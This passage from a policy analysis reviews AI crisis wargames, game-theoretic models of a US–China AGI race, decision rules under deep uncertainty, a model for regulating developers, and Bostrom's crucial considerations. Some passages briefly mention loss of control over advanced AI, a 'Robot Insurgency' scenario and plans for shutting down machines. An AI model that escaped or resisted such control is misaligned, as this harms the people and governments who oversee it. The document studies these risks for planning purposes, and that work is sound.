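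RAND has since combined results from several scenarios. One report covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of their five scenarios were about energy, one in Europe and one in Korea. The others were a surprise in cyberspace, a crisis for companies and civil society, and a scenario called Remote Control. Players considered what institutions would need if public trust, economic stability and control of the technology were all at risk of collapse. A second report draws on 17 games, held between October 2025 and February 2026, that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. Some games may appear in both reports.

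A separate programme used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups of 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet whose country had funded an AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for cyberattacks, so acting against its developer meant admitting a public failure and damaging a national asset. Then another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, and the cabinet lost its leverage over FlowGPT. Officials spent much of their time debating whether this was a national crisis, because nobody had decided beforehand what would count as one.

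*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, the largest set of sessions on a single scenario. In the scenario, which concerns biological weapons, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

| Scenario | Sessions | What players found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Ways to trace AI-enabled attacks and analyse AI models quickly, and a plan for shutting down selected machines with the help of the companies that make and run them |
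| Two Moonshots | 6 | A way to check claims about AGI, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Early warning of new diseases, and better intelligence on who is acquiring AI-enabled biological weapons |
| FlowGPT | 3 | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent capacity to evaluate AI, reviews of how exposed infrastructure is, and regular information from developers |

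Across three of these scenarios, both American and European players raised the need for governments to be able to assess AI models themselves, which gives it some weight. Other requests follow closely from the script. Players who do not know who attacked them will ask for better ways to find out, and players in a pandemic will ask for better disease surveillance. Such requests do not show that these capabilities should be funded ahead of others.

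### Intelligence Rising

In a typical RAND session, all the players are on one side, and RAND has decided in advance what will happen in the second turn. These sessions are therefore better for rehearsing how an institution responds than for discovering what a rival might do. Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers developed at Oxford and Cambridge, has opposing teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and the others play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

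*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In quite a few of them, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI. Teams seldom agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when they did, somebody often cheated. Governments mostly reacted to problems that earlier AI had already caused. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the dangers.

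The facilitators came to think that rivals need to agree, before anyone builds transformative AI, that democratic and non-democratic states will both keep their autonomy. In their exercises, careful safety work had come to nothing because the losing side started a war rather than live under the winner's values. The facilitators admit that nobody knows how to make the winner keep the agreement.

Some of these results are due in large part to the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments looked slow. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat, which might suggest cheating to players who hadn't thought of it. The game also ends soon afterwards, so cheating has few later consequences. The finding about safety is harder to attribute to the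 rules, since the facilitator usually suggested delay and the players still refused. But they knew that a bad dice roll wouldn't hurt any real people.

The lessons also come from only three facilitators, who had helped design the game and had run it themselves. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Players acting as China tended to take safety seriously, but this is mostly a guess by people outside China about how it would behave. The 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues lists 21 games in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight online, with none held in China.

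### The race as a formal game

A game-theoretic model uses numbers instead of human players. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI first.

Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 6. If only one accelerates, it has a three in four chance of winning, so it can expect 8 and the other country can expect 4. Acceleration by either country also makes the resulting AGI more dangerous, which lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount. The table shows one country's expected payoff when that amount is 1 and when it is 3.

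| This country | Its rival | Payoff if the danger costs 1 | Payoff if the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |

When the danger amounts to a loss of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful does not help because each country gains by breaking it.

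When the loss from the danger is 3, a country does better by matching its rival. Being careful yields 6 rather than 5 against a careful rival, and accelerating yields 3 rather than 1 against an accelerating one. Both being careful and both accelerating are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium once the loss exceeds 2, which is the expected value a country gains by accelerating alone before that loss is subtracted.

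Two governments that both fear AGI could still end up racing. If the harm is set at 3, a country does better by being careful only when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If the harm is set at 10, it needs to be only one-fifth sure. Inspections that raise confidence are most useful when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. Both governments also have to recognise the danger. If one puts the harm at 1, it will accelerate, and the other will do the same once it realises this.

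In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root of RAND (2026) builds a more hostile version in stages, starting with a single-round game between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", sudden military advantages that come with AGI breakthroughs, which make the competition worse. If such a weapon raised the value of coming first in the table from 10 to 18, a country that accelerated alone would expect 11 after subtracting 3 for the danger, compared with 10 if both were careful, so the prisoner's dilemma would return.

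The next stage is repeated play. Game theorists know that repetition can support cooperation, because a country that cheats today can be punished tomorrow, but in Root's model repetition adds to the instability. Abraham and colleagues find that the result depends partly on how soon AGI is likely to end the game. Suppose the danger does 1 unit of harm, and in each year before AGI arrives both countries gain 2 if they are careful or 1 if they both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gains 3 that year. Each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. With these numbers, the threat keeps both careful only if the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is below one half.

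Root next allows pre-emptive strikes, which add to the instability. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon has a reason to attack first, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner.

Root's last stage is the only one in which the two countries could rationally cooperate on stopping the spread of AGI, because it adds catastrophic risks that both share and that accumulate over time. These risks come from misuse of AI, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems. The shared cost in the table has the same effect once it is large enough.

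*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to go to war to prevent it, and a hurried project is more likely to lose control of what it builds. On this view, the greater the advantage superintelligence would bring, the more dangerous it is to race for it, and the countries face a problem of trust instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

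CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, questions how much a country would gain by reaching AGI first. It argues that the country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. This would narrow the gap between first and second place and give countries less reason to accelerate. Root's opening result also depends on sabotage being worthwhile, which Mazarr's objections to MAIM cast doubt on.

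Abraham and colleagues also make the less conspicuous but equally important assumption that one accelerating country creates all of the danger, so a country that stays careful while its rival races does not make the world safer. Suppose instead that one racing country reduces everyone's payoff by 3 and two reduce it by 6. Against an accelerating rival, being careful would then yield 1 and accelerating would yield 0. Each country would do better by being careful whatever the other did, and the race would disappear without a treaty. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

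### What a planner can conclude

The conclusions of a model of this kind depend on payoffs the analyst chose, so it cannot establish whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Analysts can use it to find which payoffs affect the answer and how much they would have to change to alter it. An official who wants a treaty can then see that persuading Beijing that the danger is shared, or improving inspections, may matter more than securing another promise.

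One session of a game with people may be enough to reveal that a reaction is possible, or that a plan has a gap nobody had noticed. Games are much less useful for estimating how likely a reaction is. If one group in five would respond in a certain way, four sessions would miss that response about 41% of the time, and ten would miss it about 11% of the time. More sessions would not solve this if organisers kept inviting similar people. Of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former officials. Organisers also have little chance to see how officials would handle a false alarm when the crises in their games nearly always get worse.

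A government considering the four-year delay could use both tools before approaching its rivals. It could ask specialists on China to play the Chinese government, without a script, and look for responses that its own staff had missed, such as accepting the deal while moving research to a hidden site. It could then use a simple model to estimate how high the chance of inspectors finding the site would have to be to deter cheating. If inspectors could not realistically achieve that, the planners should add futures in which the rival signs and cheats, and retest the research programmes.

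## Choosing a strategy when probabilities are disputed

Stress tests and games can show a planner how each strategy might fail, but the planner still has to choose one. Suppose a foundation's advisers disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. The foundation can Sprint, putting its whole budget into work that produces results within two years, Build slowly by training researchers and founding institutions, or run a Mixed programme. The table shows the benefit of each strategy in invented units.

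| Strategy | AI arrives early | AI arrives midway | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| Build slowly | 5 | 45 | 80 |
| Mixed | 40 | 45 | 50 |

No strategy is best in all three futures, so the foundation needs a rule for weighing one future against another. In the formulas below, u(a, s) is the benefit of strategy a in future s, and p(s) is the probability of that future.

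### Four decision rules

The standard rule is to maximise expected value. For each strategy, the planner multiplies the benefit in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results, then picks the strategy with the highest total. The expected value of strategy a is EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), where p(s) is the probability of future s, u(a, s) is the benefit of strategy a in that future, and Σ means the sum over all futures. An adviser who puts the chances of early, midway and late arrival at 60%, 25% and 15% would value Sprint at 0.60 × 60 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.15 × 15 = 47. Two other advisers give different probabilities.

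| Odds (early/midway/late) | Sprint | Build slowly | Mixed | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/25/15 | 47 | 26.25 | 42.75 | Sprint |
| 40/30/30 | 39 | 39.5 | 44.5 | Mixed |
| 25/35/40 | 33.25 | 49 | 45.75 | Build slowly |

Each adviser recommends a different strategy, although all three accept the same table of benefits. The other rules do without probabilities.

Under maximin, the planner finds the worst outcome of each strategy and picks the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, the planner chooses the strategy a that maximises min u(a, s), where the minimum is over all futures s. The worst outcomes are 15 for Sprint, 5 for Build slowly and 40 for Mixed, so the planner picks Mixed.

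Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the strategy a that minimises max r(a, s), its largest regret in any future s. Regret is r(a, s) = max u(b, s) − u(a, s), where the maximum is over every available strategy b. The best available benefits in the three futures are 60, 45 and 80. Sprint's largest regret is therefore 65, if AI arrives late, and Build slowly's is 55, if it arrives early. Mixed is again the best choice, with a largest regret of 30.

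*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then seeking the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. In the simplest version, the planner sets a threshold t and picks the strategy for which u(a, s) ≥ t in the most futures. With a threshold of 40, Sprint succeeds in one future, Build slowly in two and Mixed in all three.

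### How the verdicts can change

All three rules that don't use probabilities favour Mixed, but this depends on the invented numbers. Suppose running two programmes at once distracted the staff and lowered Mixed's benefits by 10 units in every future, to 30, 35 and 40. Mixed would still win under maximin and minimax regret. But it would reach the threshold of 40 in only one future, so a robust satisficer would switch to Build slowly. The adviser with odds of 40/30/30 would also switch to Build slowly.

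The threshold matters just as much. With the original benefits, a threshold of 15 leaves Sprint and Mixed tied, and a threshold of 45 leaves Build slowly and Mixed tied. At 55, Mixed fails in every future, while the other two strategies each succeed in one. A foundation that saw the table first could choose a threshold to justify the strategy it already preferred.

Maximin can lead a planner to give up a lot in other futures for a small improvement in the worst case. If the foundation also had a Steady strategy that yielded 41 in every future, maximin would rank it above Mixed. Choosing Steady over Mixed would gain the foundation 1 unit if AI arrived early, but lose it 4 if AI arrived midway and 9 if it arrived late.

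Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, which is that a proposal the foundation will not adopt can change its choice between the other options. Suppose that, instead of Steady, someone proposes a Long programme that yields 0, 10 and 110. The best available benefit from late arrival rises from 80 to 110, so Mixed's largest regret rises from 30 to 60. The largest regret for Build slowly is still 55, and the Long programme's is 60. Under minimax regret, the foundation should therefore switch from Mixed to Build slowly. Under the other three rules, the new proposal would not change how Mixed compares with Build slowly.

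How planners draw up a decision table can matter more than which rule they apply to it. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision theorists have mostly studied how to choose once someone has listed the actions, divided up the futures and described the outcomes. Helgeson recounts a simplified study of Boston's water supply in which analysts started from a goal of at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year. They then calculated which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs fall short. This left only two futures, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists had to estimate only the chance of crossing the boundary between them.

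Such a simple division makes the probabilities more trustworthy but the outcomes vaguer, since "too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a ruinous one. The foundation faces the same trade-off. Its early future may cover both AI arriving in six months, when even a Sprint would achieve little, and AI arriving in three years. Dividing that future in two would make the estimated benefits more accurate, but the advisers would have to agree on odds for narrower ranges of dates.

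### Keeping several sets of odds

The foundation can keep every set of odds that the evidence allows, rather than choose one adviser's. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of robust satisficing, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) compare this collection to a committee in which each member has definite odds.

People often treat unknown odds differently from known ones, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. In one of his examples, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds can justify both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

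Both choices make sense for someone who keeps a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst odds. Red has a known one in three chance, whereas black might have none. "Black or yellow" has a known two in three chance, whereas "red or yellow" might have only one in three. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

Planners can combine the committee's judgements in several ways. If they accept any strategy that is best under at least one member's odds, all three of the foundation's strategies qualify, so the rule doesn't narrow the choice. No strategy is best under every member's odds, so requiring that would rule out all three. If planners apply maximin to the expected values, they choose Mixed, because its lowest expected value is 42.75, compared with 33.25 for Sprint and 26.25 for Build slowly. If they instead take a weighted average of each strategy's highest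 and lowest expected values, Mixed scores best unless the highest value gets more than about 84% of the weight.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that these methods give too much weight to single members or to the extremes. With the last two, for example, a strategy gets no credit for doing well under moderate odds.

The foundation can also put off choosing a rule and work out which odds would favour each strategy. Compared with Mixed, Build slowly gains 30 if AI arrives late, loses 35 if it arrives early and does equally well if it arrives midway. It is therefore better whenever late arrival is more than seven-sixths as likely as early arrival. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a similar study of climate policy from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert mapped the probabilities of severe climate damage and of unusual economic behaviour at which a carbon tax did better with technology subsidies than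 without them. Advisers who cannot agree on exact odds may still agree on which strategy the odds favour.

### The case for robust satisficing

The philosopher John Broome has advised governments dealing with climate change to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. The main argument for robustness is that someone following this advice would choose the policy that is best under their guess even if it would be disastrous under other odds that the evidence also allows. A robust satisficer would check whether each policy's expected value is good enough under each set of odds, and choose the policy that passes under the largest share of them. The Mixed policy passes a threshold of 40 under any odds, because it never yields less than 40.

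Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to this argument. One is that it supports robustness but gives no reason to settle for "good enough". Planners could instead choose the strategy that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments, as Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. If the foundation gave equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to its three futures, Build slowly would be best under about 46% of assignments, Mixed under 30% and Sprint under 24%. Starr's rule therefore favours Build slowly, whereas a robust satisficer with a threshold of 40 would choose Mixed.

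Mogensen and Thorstad draw a possible answer from voting theory. Starr's rule works like an election in which each set of odds counts as one vote for the policy that does best under it, so similar policies can split the vote. If the foundation considered two nearly identical versions of Build slowly, each might get 23%, and Mixed would win with 30%. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable, so near-copies do not take votes from each other. This is an advantage for planners, because any policy can be divided into many versions.

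The advantage depends on a fixed threshold. Lempert's group at RAND usually defines a satisfactory result as one with small regret, which changes with the list of options. If a planner counted the futures in which regret was 30 or less, Mixed would score three out of three. Adding the Long programme to the list would lower Mixed's score to two, tying it with Build slowly. Lempert and his co-authors defend regret by arguing that leaders want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think stable choices matter more, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If no policy could stop the planet from becoming too hot for life, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

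They do not go so far as to endorse robust satisficing, because approval voting is better than the simplest voting system but may not be better than others that need no threshold. We also cannot resolve the question from experience soon, because the long-term results of decisions made this way are decades away.

Their other objection is that robust satisficing may depend on hidden probabilities. To say that a strategy succeeds in most futures, a planner has to decide how much each future counts. In the foundation's table, Build slowly reaches the threshold in two futures and Sprint in one. But if the planner divides early arrival into five years with the same benefits, Sprint succeeds in five futures out of seven and Build slowly in only two. Counting futures ranks the strategies as expected value would if every future were equally likely and only reaching the threshold had value.

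The statistician Leonard Savage identified a similar difficulty with counting sets of odds. If the foundation gives its three advisers equal weight, it can average their odds to get a single set, roughly 42/30/28, and use that to maximise expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one adviser's odds were correct. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for an equally vague opinion, which the whole set of odds represents better than any of its members. Weighting the members would then measure support rather than express a guess about who is right. But researchers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when planners count futures instead of odds, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

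This challenge matters little when one strategy is good enough in every future, as Mixed is here, because that strategy wins however the planner weights the futures. In harder cases, every strategy fails in some futures. The two research programmes tested earlier in 200 futures failed in 73 of them, and deciding whether that is acceptable requires a judgement about how likely those 73 are. It is better to state that judgement openly than to leave it implicit in the design of the grid.

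### Is robustness just ambiguity aversion?

Bostrom's advice in 2014 to favour work that is robustly good drew a related objection. A reader in *Superintelligence 29* wrote that it sounded like ambiguity aversion, which is usually undesirable. Ellsberg's urn, in which two thirds of the balls are black or yellow in unknown proportion, shows how this aversion can be costly. One ticket pays $90 if the ball drawn is black, and another pays $90 if it is yellow. Someone who values each ticket by its worst possible odds would refuse to pay $10 for either. Yet the two together cost $20 and have a known two in three chance of paying $90, so they are worth $60 on average. A foundation that rejected every grant with an uncertain payoff could make the same mistake if some of those grants would succeed exactly where others failed. It can avoid this by judging its grants as a whole.

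The objection has less force when the uncertainty is a disagreement within a group. The adviser who favours Sprint would expect to lose 4.25 units of value by choosing Mixed instead, and 20.75 by choosing Build slowly. The adviser who favours Build slowly would expect to lose 3.25 units by choosing Mixed and 15.75 by choosing Sprint. Two people who each maximise expected value, and have no aversion to ambiguity, could therefore agree on Mixed as a compromise because each expects to lose little by it.

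The same reader suggested another defence, which Bostrom had not made. If people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate projects that do well only under particular assumptions. Paying attention to robustness could correct for this.

An example shows how the error arises even without wishful thinking. A planner compares five familiar projects, each truly worth 40, with five speculative ones, each truly worth 35. The estimates for the familiar projects are accurate, but each speculative project is equally likely to look 20 units better or 20 units worse than it is. At least one speculative project will therefore appear worth 55 with 97% probability. The planner will then choose a project that looks worth 55 and get 35, when a familiar project would have yielded 40.

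This is a good reason to distrust high estimates based on weak evidence, but only an indirect reason to prefer robust strategies. The direct remedy is to lower the unreliable estimates and compare expected values. Choosing a robust strategy is a reasonable substitute when nobody knows how much to lower them, provided that the robust strategy's benefits are better understood. Mixed might be as overrated as Sprint, and lowering its estimates by 10 units would put it below the threshold in two futures.

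In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord warns against the common mistake of choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than one that maximises impact. People dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless. Ord argues that the project may still have been the best bet, even if they feel like chumps afterwards.

Minimax regret measures lost benefit rather than embarrassment, but it has a similar problem because it ignores how likely the regret is. If the advisers came to agree on odds of 10/10/80, Build slowly would have an expected value of 69 and Mixed 48.5. A planner using minimax regret would still choose Mixed, giving up 20.5 units of expected value to guard against early arrival. Ord's warning is most useful when the planner has some idea of the odds. If equally credible advisers give odds ranging from 60/25/15 to 25/35/40,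 a planner who aims to maximise impact still has to decide whose odds to use.

### Regulating a developer who learns in private

Regulators have a version of this problem when developers discover a technology's dangers before anyone else does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) applies maximin to it. In the paper's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the regulator and the developer start out agreeing on the probability that it is beneficial. The developer may learn more by developing the technology further, but development is irreversible. At any level of confidence, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does, perhaps because other people would suffer part of the harm.

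The regulator does not know how fast the developer will learn, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a schedule of taxes that gives the regulator the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the developer learns. They prove that one such schedule charges a fixed fee for starting risky research, adds no further tax as the research proceeds, and sets a hard limit on how far the research may go.

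An invented three-stage example shows how to set the fee and the limit. The figures are total expected gains compared with not starting, assuming nobody learns anything along the way.

| Research stops after | Developer's gain | Public's gain, before the fee | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Stage 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Stage 3 | 11 | −4 | 7 |

The sum is highest at stage 2, so the regulator sets the limit there. The fee is 9, the developer's whole expected gain at that stage. The regulator values the fee as much as any other public benefit, so its payoff is 2 + 9 = 11.

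Each part of the schedule helps to guarantee that payoff. A developer that expects to learn nothing breaks even after paying the fee, so it is only just willing to start. The chance to learn cannot make starting less attractive, because the developer could ignore what it learned. The regulator can therefore count on the fee.

Because the developer pays no further tax once research is under way, it responds fully to bad news. If it stops before the limit, the more cautious regulator would have wanted it to stop too. A tax that rose with each stage might make the developer stop when the regulator would prefer it to continue.

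The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose that one more stage would gain the developer and the public 10 units each if the technology is beneficial, but that the developer would lose 10 and the public 30 if it is harmful. The developer will continue if it is more than 50% confident that the technology is beneficial, but the regulator would want it to be more than 75% confident. Tests that find no problem might raise the developer's confidence to 60%. The developer then expects to gain 2 by continuing, while the public can expect to lose 6. The regulator sees only that the developer wants to continue, and can't tell whether it is 60% or 95% confident. A tax on each stage would discourage some weak optimists, but the developer might learn just enough to find continuing worthwhile despite the tax.

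Under this schedule, the regulator's payoff is lowest, at 11, when the developer learns nothing. No other schedule can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing under any schedule, and the two sides can then gain at most 11 in total. The drawback is that the limit also stops developers who have good reason to be confident.

Weak optimism is likely when a technology's main danger is a rare disaster, since every uneventful month makes developers somewhat more confident. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this to the claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. They show that without a firm limit, a developer that learns a little may do more harm than one that learns nothing.

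The revision also shows that the limit is the part of the result that depends least on the regulator's goals. When the revision leaves tax revenue out of the regulator's payoff, the starting fee disappears. The limit remains but moves to the point that is best for the public alone, which is stage 1 in the example. The regulator can then relax or tighten the limit as its own evidence changes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo liken their proposal to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under lighter rules but within limits. More than 50 jurisdictions had created sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little evidence that they are good policy. The available studies suggest that sandboxes help participating firms, but don't show whether anyone else benefits. Allen also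 observed financial regulators promoting the firms they had admitted. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret this as a hidden subsidy, which would make firms slower to stop when they discover a problem. If they are right, the failures of real sandboxes are not evidence against a version without subsidies, but that version has no record of success either.

The model omits much of what makes AI hard to regulate. It has a single developer. The revision accounts for competition by making that developer more willing to take risks, but it includes no foreign laboratory beyond the regulator's reach. In the model, the regulator can always see how far development has gone and can enforce the limit. Doing this for AI would be as hard as policing a moratorium.

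Koh and Sanguanmoo apply maximin to what the developer might learn and, in some results, to what the developer stands to gain or lose, but not to the chance that the technology is harmful. The regulator therefore still needs an agreed starting probability of harm to set the limit. Experts disagree widely about that probability for advanced AI, and two officials who follow the same theorem can arrive at different limits if one thinks harm unlikely and the other thinks it probable. Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that planning for the worst case is often a good guide to policy, but they defend it here because weak optimism is both plausible and potentially very damaging.

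## When further thought reverses the answer

In the foundation's decision table, every strategy did some good in every future, and the advisers disagreed only about the odds. But suppose that Build slowly trains researchers who mostly go on to make AI more powerful, and that this does more harm than their safety work does good. Its value under late arrival might then be −80 instead of 80. No decision rule would reveal the mistake, because every rule takes the numbers in the table as given.

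A discovery of this kind is a crucial consideration. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) describes someone walking through a forest with a map and compass. The walker makes small corrections to the route and works out how much water to carry, then notices that the compass needle has come loose from its magnet, which makes all the careful work on direction worthless. Similarly, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some broad subgoal, such as promoting a technology, without changing the planner's ultimate aim.

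Sometimes each new crucial consideration reverses the conclusion drawn from the last. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder and illustrates it with voting. The ladder starts with the claim that people should vote to help elect the better candidate. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so they should spend the time on something else. But a deciding vote would affect millions of people, so even a tiny chance of casting one makes voting worthwhile. Bostrom's slides continue to a tenth rung without reaching a final answer.

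### Bostrom's ladder for nanotechnology

The talk's main example is whether to favour more funding for nanotechnology.

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because it could also lead to weapons that threaten humanity's survival.
3. Fund it, because somebody will almost certainly develop it eventually, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it.
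4. Don't add funding, because the responsible developers are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it heavily now, because nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer to finish.
6. Oppose funding, because it would be safer for superintelligence or universal surveillance to come first.
7. Don't oppose funding, because that would antagonise scientists who might otherwise agree to add safeguards.

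Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the seventh rung is the last.

The fifth rung, from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is the least intuitive. Suppose a project would take 20 years if it started today, or 12 years if it started ten years from now with better tools. Waiting would delay the technology by only two years, from year 20 to year 22. If serious preparation begins only when the project does, waiting would also cut the time for preparation from 20 years to 12. But if people would start preparing today either way, waiting would give them 22 years instead of 20. The answer depends on what prompts people to prepare, which a planner can investigate. AI's history gives Drexler some support. RAND's crisis games and strategy papers on AGI date mostly from 2025 and 2026, when several companies were already racing to build it.

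A later rung does not always outweigh an earlier one, and its weight can depend on who is deciding. The seventh rung matters to a small group of campaigners because they have little influence over national funding and need scientists' goodwill. A finance ministry that sets the budget has much less reason to care about it.

Bostrom suggests several reasons why people who try to improve the whole future so often reverse their conclusions. Billions of people have tried to live a good life and learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation over millions of years. Superintelligence may also be close enough for people to begin to see what will matter, but too far away for them to see it clearly. This makes even trivial improvements hard to judge. If a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time, the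 main effect might be to bring dangerous AI slightly closer.

### A ladder for founding a safety-minded AI laboratory

Suppose the foundation could help start an AI company whose founders care about safety. People have already made most of the arguments for and against this, though often about other decisions.

One argument for working on a potentially dangerous technology is that safety-minded people can change the field from the inside. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that slower progress towards AGI would usually be safer, yet took part in AGI research. Häggström (2014) explains in *Superintelligence odds and ends III* that taking part might help raise the very low proportion of AI researchers who cared about controlling advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave similar advice, expecting the harm from speeding up a technology to be small compared with the benefit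 of having people in a position to influence how it develops.

But the company would also bring advanced AI closer, and Bostrom wanted AI to come somewhat later than it otherwise would. Häggström answers that what matters is how fast AGI approaches relative to progress on controlling it. Suppose AGI is 10 years away and the necessary safety work would take 12 years at the present rate. If the new company sped up progress towards AGI by 10%, AGI would arrive in about nine years, and the safety work would be ready in time only if the company also sped that up by at least 32%.

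Another objection is that a new company at the frontier would increase competition. Bostrom wanted the leading project to be many years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. A new competitor would make such a lead less likely, and in Bostrom's racing model the danger rises with the number of teams. This objection was stronger ten years ago. By early 2026 the top American companies were within about two months of one another, so there was little lead for a newcomer to reduce.

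Supporters could point to Alexander's fallback plan, a joint pause by the companies that take alignment most seriously. The plan requires such companies to be at the frontier, but it also requires them to stop when necessary. OpenAI released Astra after only a short pause in training, which suggests that a company with investors and customers to satisfy may find it hard to stop, whatever its founders intended.

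Drexler's point about preparation leads to another argument for a new company. Outside assessments can depend on a company's cooperation, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, so a new company that opened itself to inspection might give the world earlier warning than a secretive rival would.

Nobody has a formula for weighing these arguments against each other. Before it commits any money, though, the foundation could look into the facts they raise, such as how the company would divide its computing power and who could overrule a decision to stop.

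### Second-guessing

Drexler argues for starting work early on a dangerous technology because of how other people will react to that work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives this as an example of second-guessing, which means supporting an option that looks worse because of the responses it is likely to provoke. Häggström quotes Bostrom on why this can be tempting. Once a proposal enters politics, people will ignore it, misunderstand it or use it for their own purposes, and it may bounce around "like a pinball". Someone who wants AI to arrive slowly might therefore call for a crash programme, hoping to frighten the public into preparing.

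Häggström is very uneasy about people saying whatever they think will have the best effect, because if everyone did so, nobody could tell what anyone believes. A reader of his post replied that politics had surely reached that point already. Bostrom similarly worried that people who try to outwit one another waste time and energy, and make it harder for anyone to be believed when they speak sincerely.

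The objection applies to misleading people, not to predicting how they will react. A government that drops its proposal for a four-year delay because it fears spurring its rival on has considered a reaction without deceiving anyone. One test is whether the plan would still work if its reasons became public. A government could openly start a research project early so that preparation also starts early. Someone who calls for a crash programme to alarm people into preparing would fail the test, and might get the crash programme without the preparation.

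### Simple and complex cluelessness

If a further argument might reverse any conclusion, a planner may wonder whether anyone knows which actions do good overall. The philosopher James Lenman turned a version of this worry into an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a 2009 MIT ethics handout, explains that many actions affect who will be born, and that the effects then spread through history in ways nobody can trace, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny share of the total.

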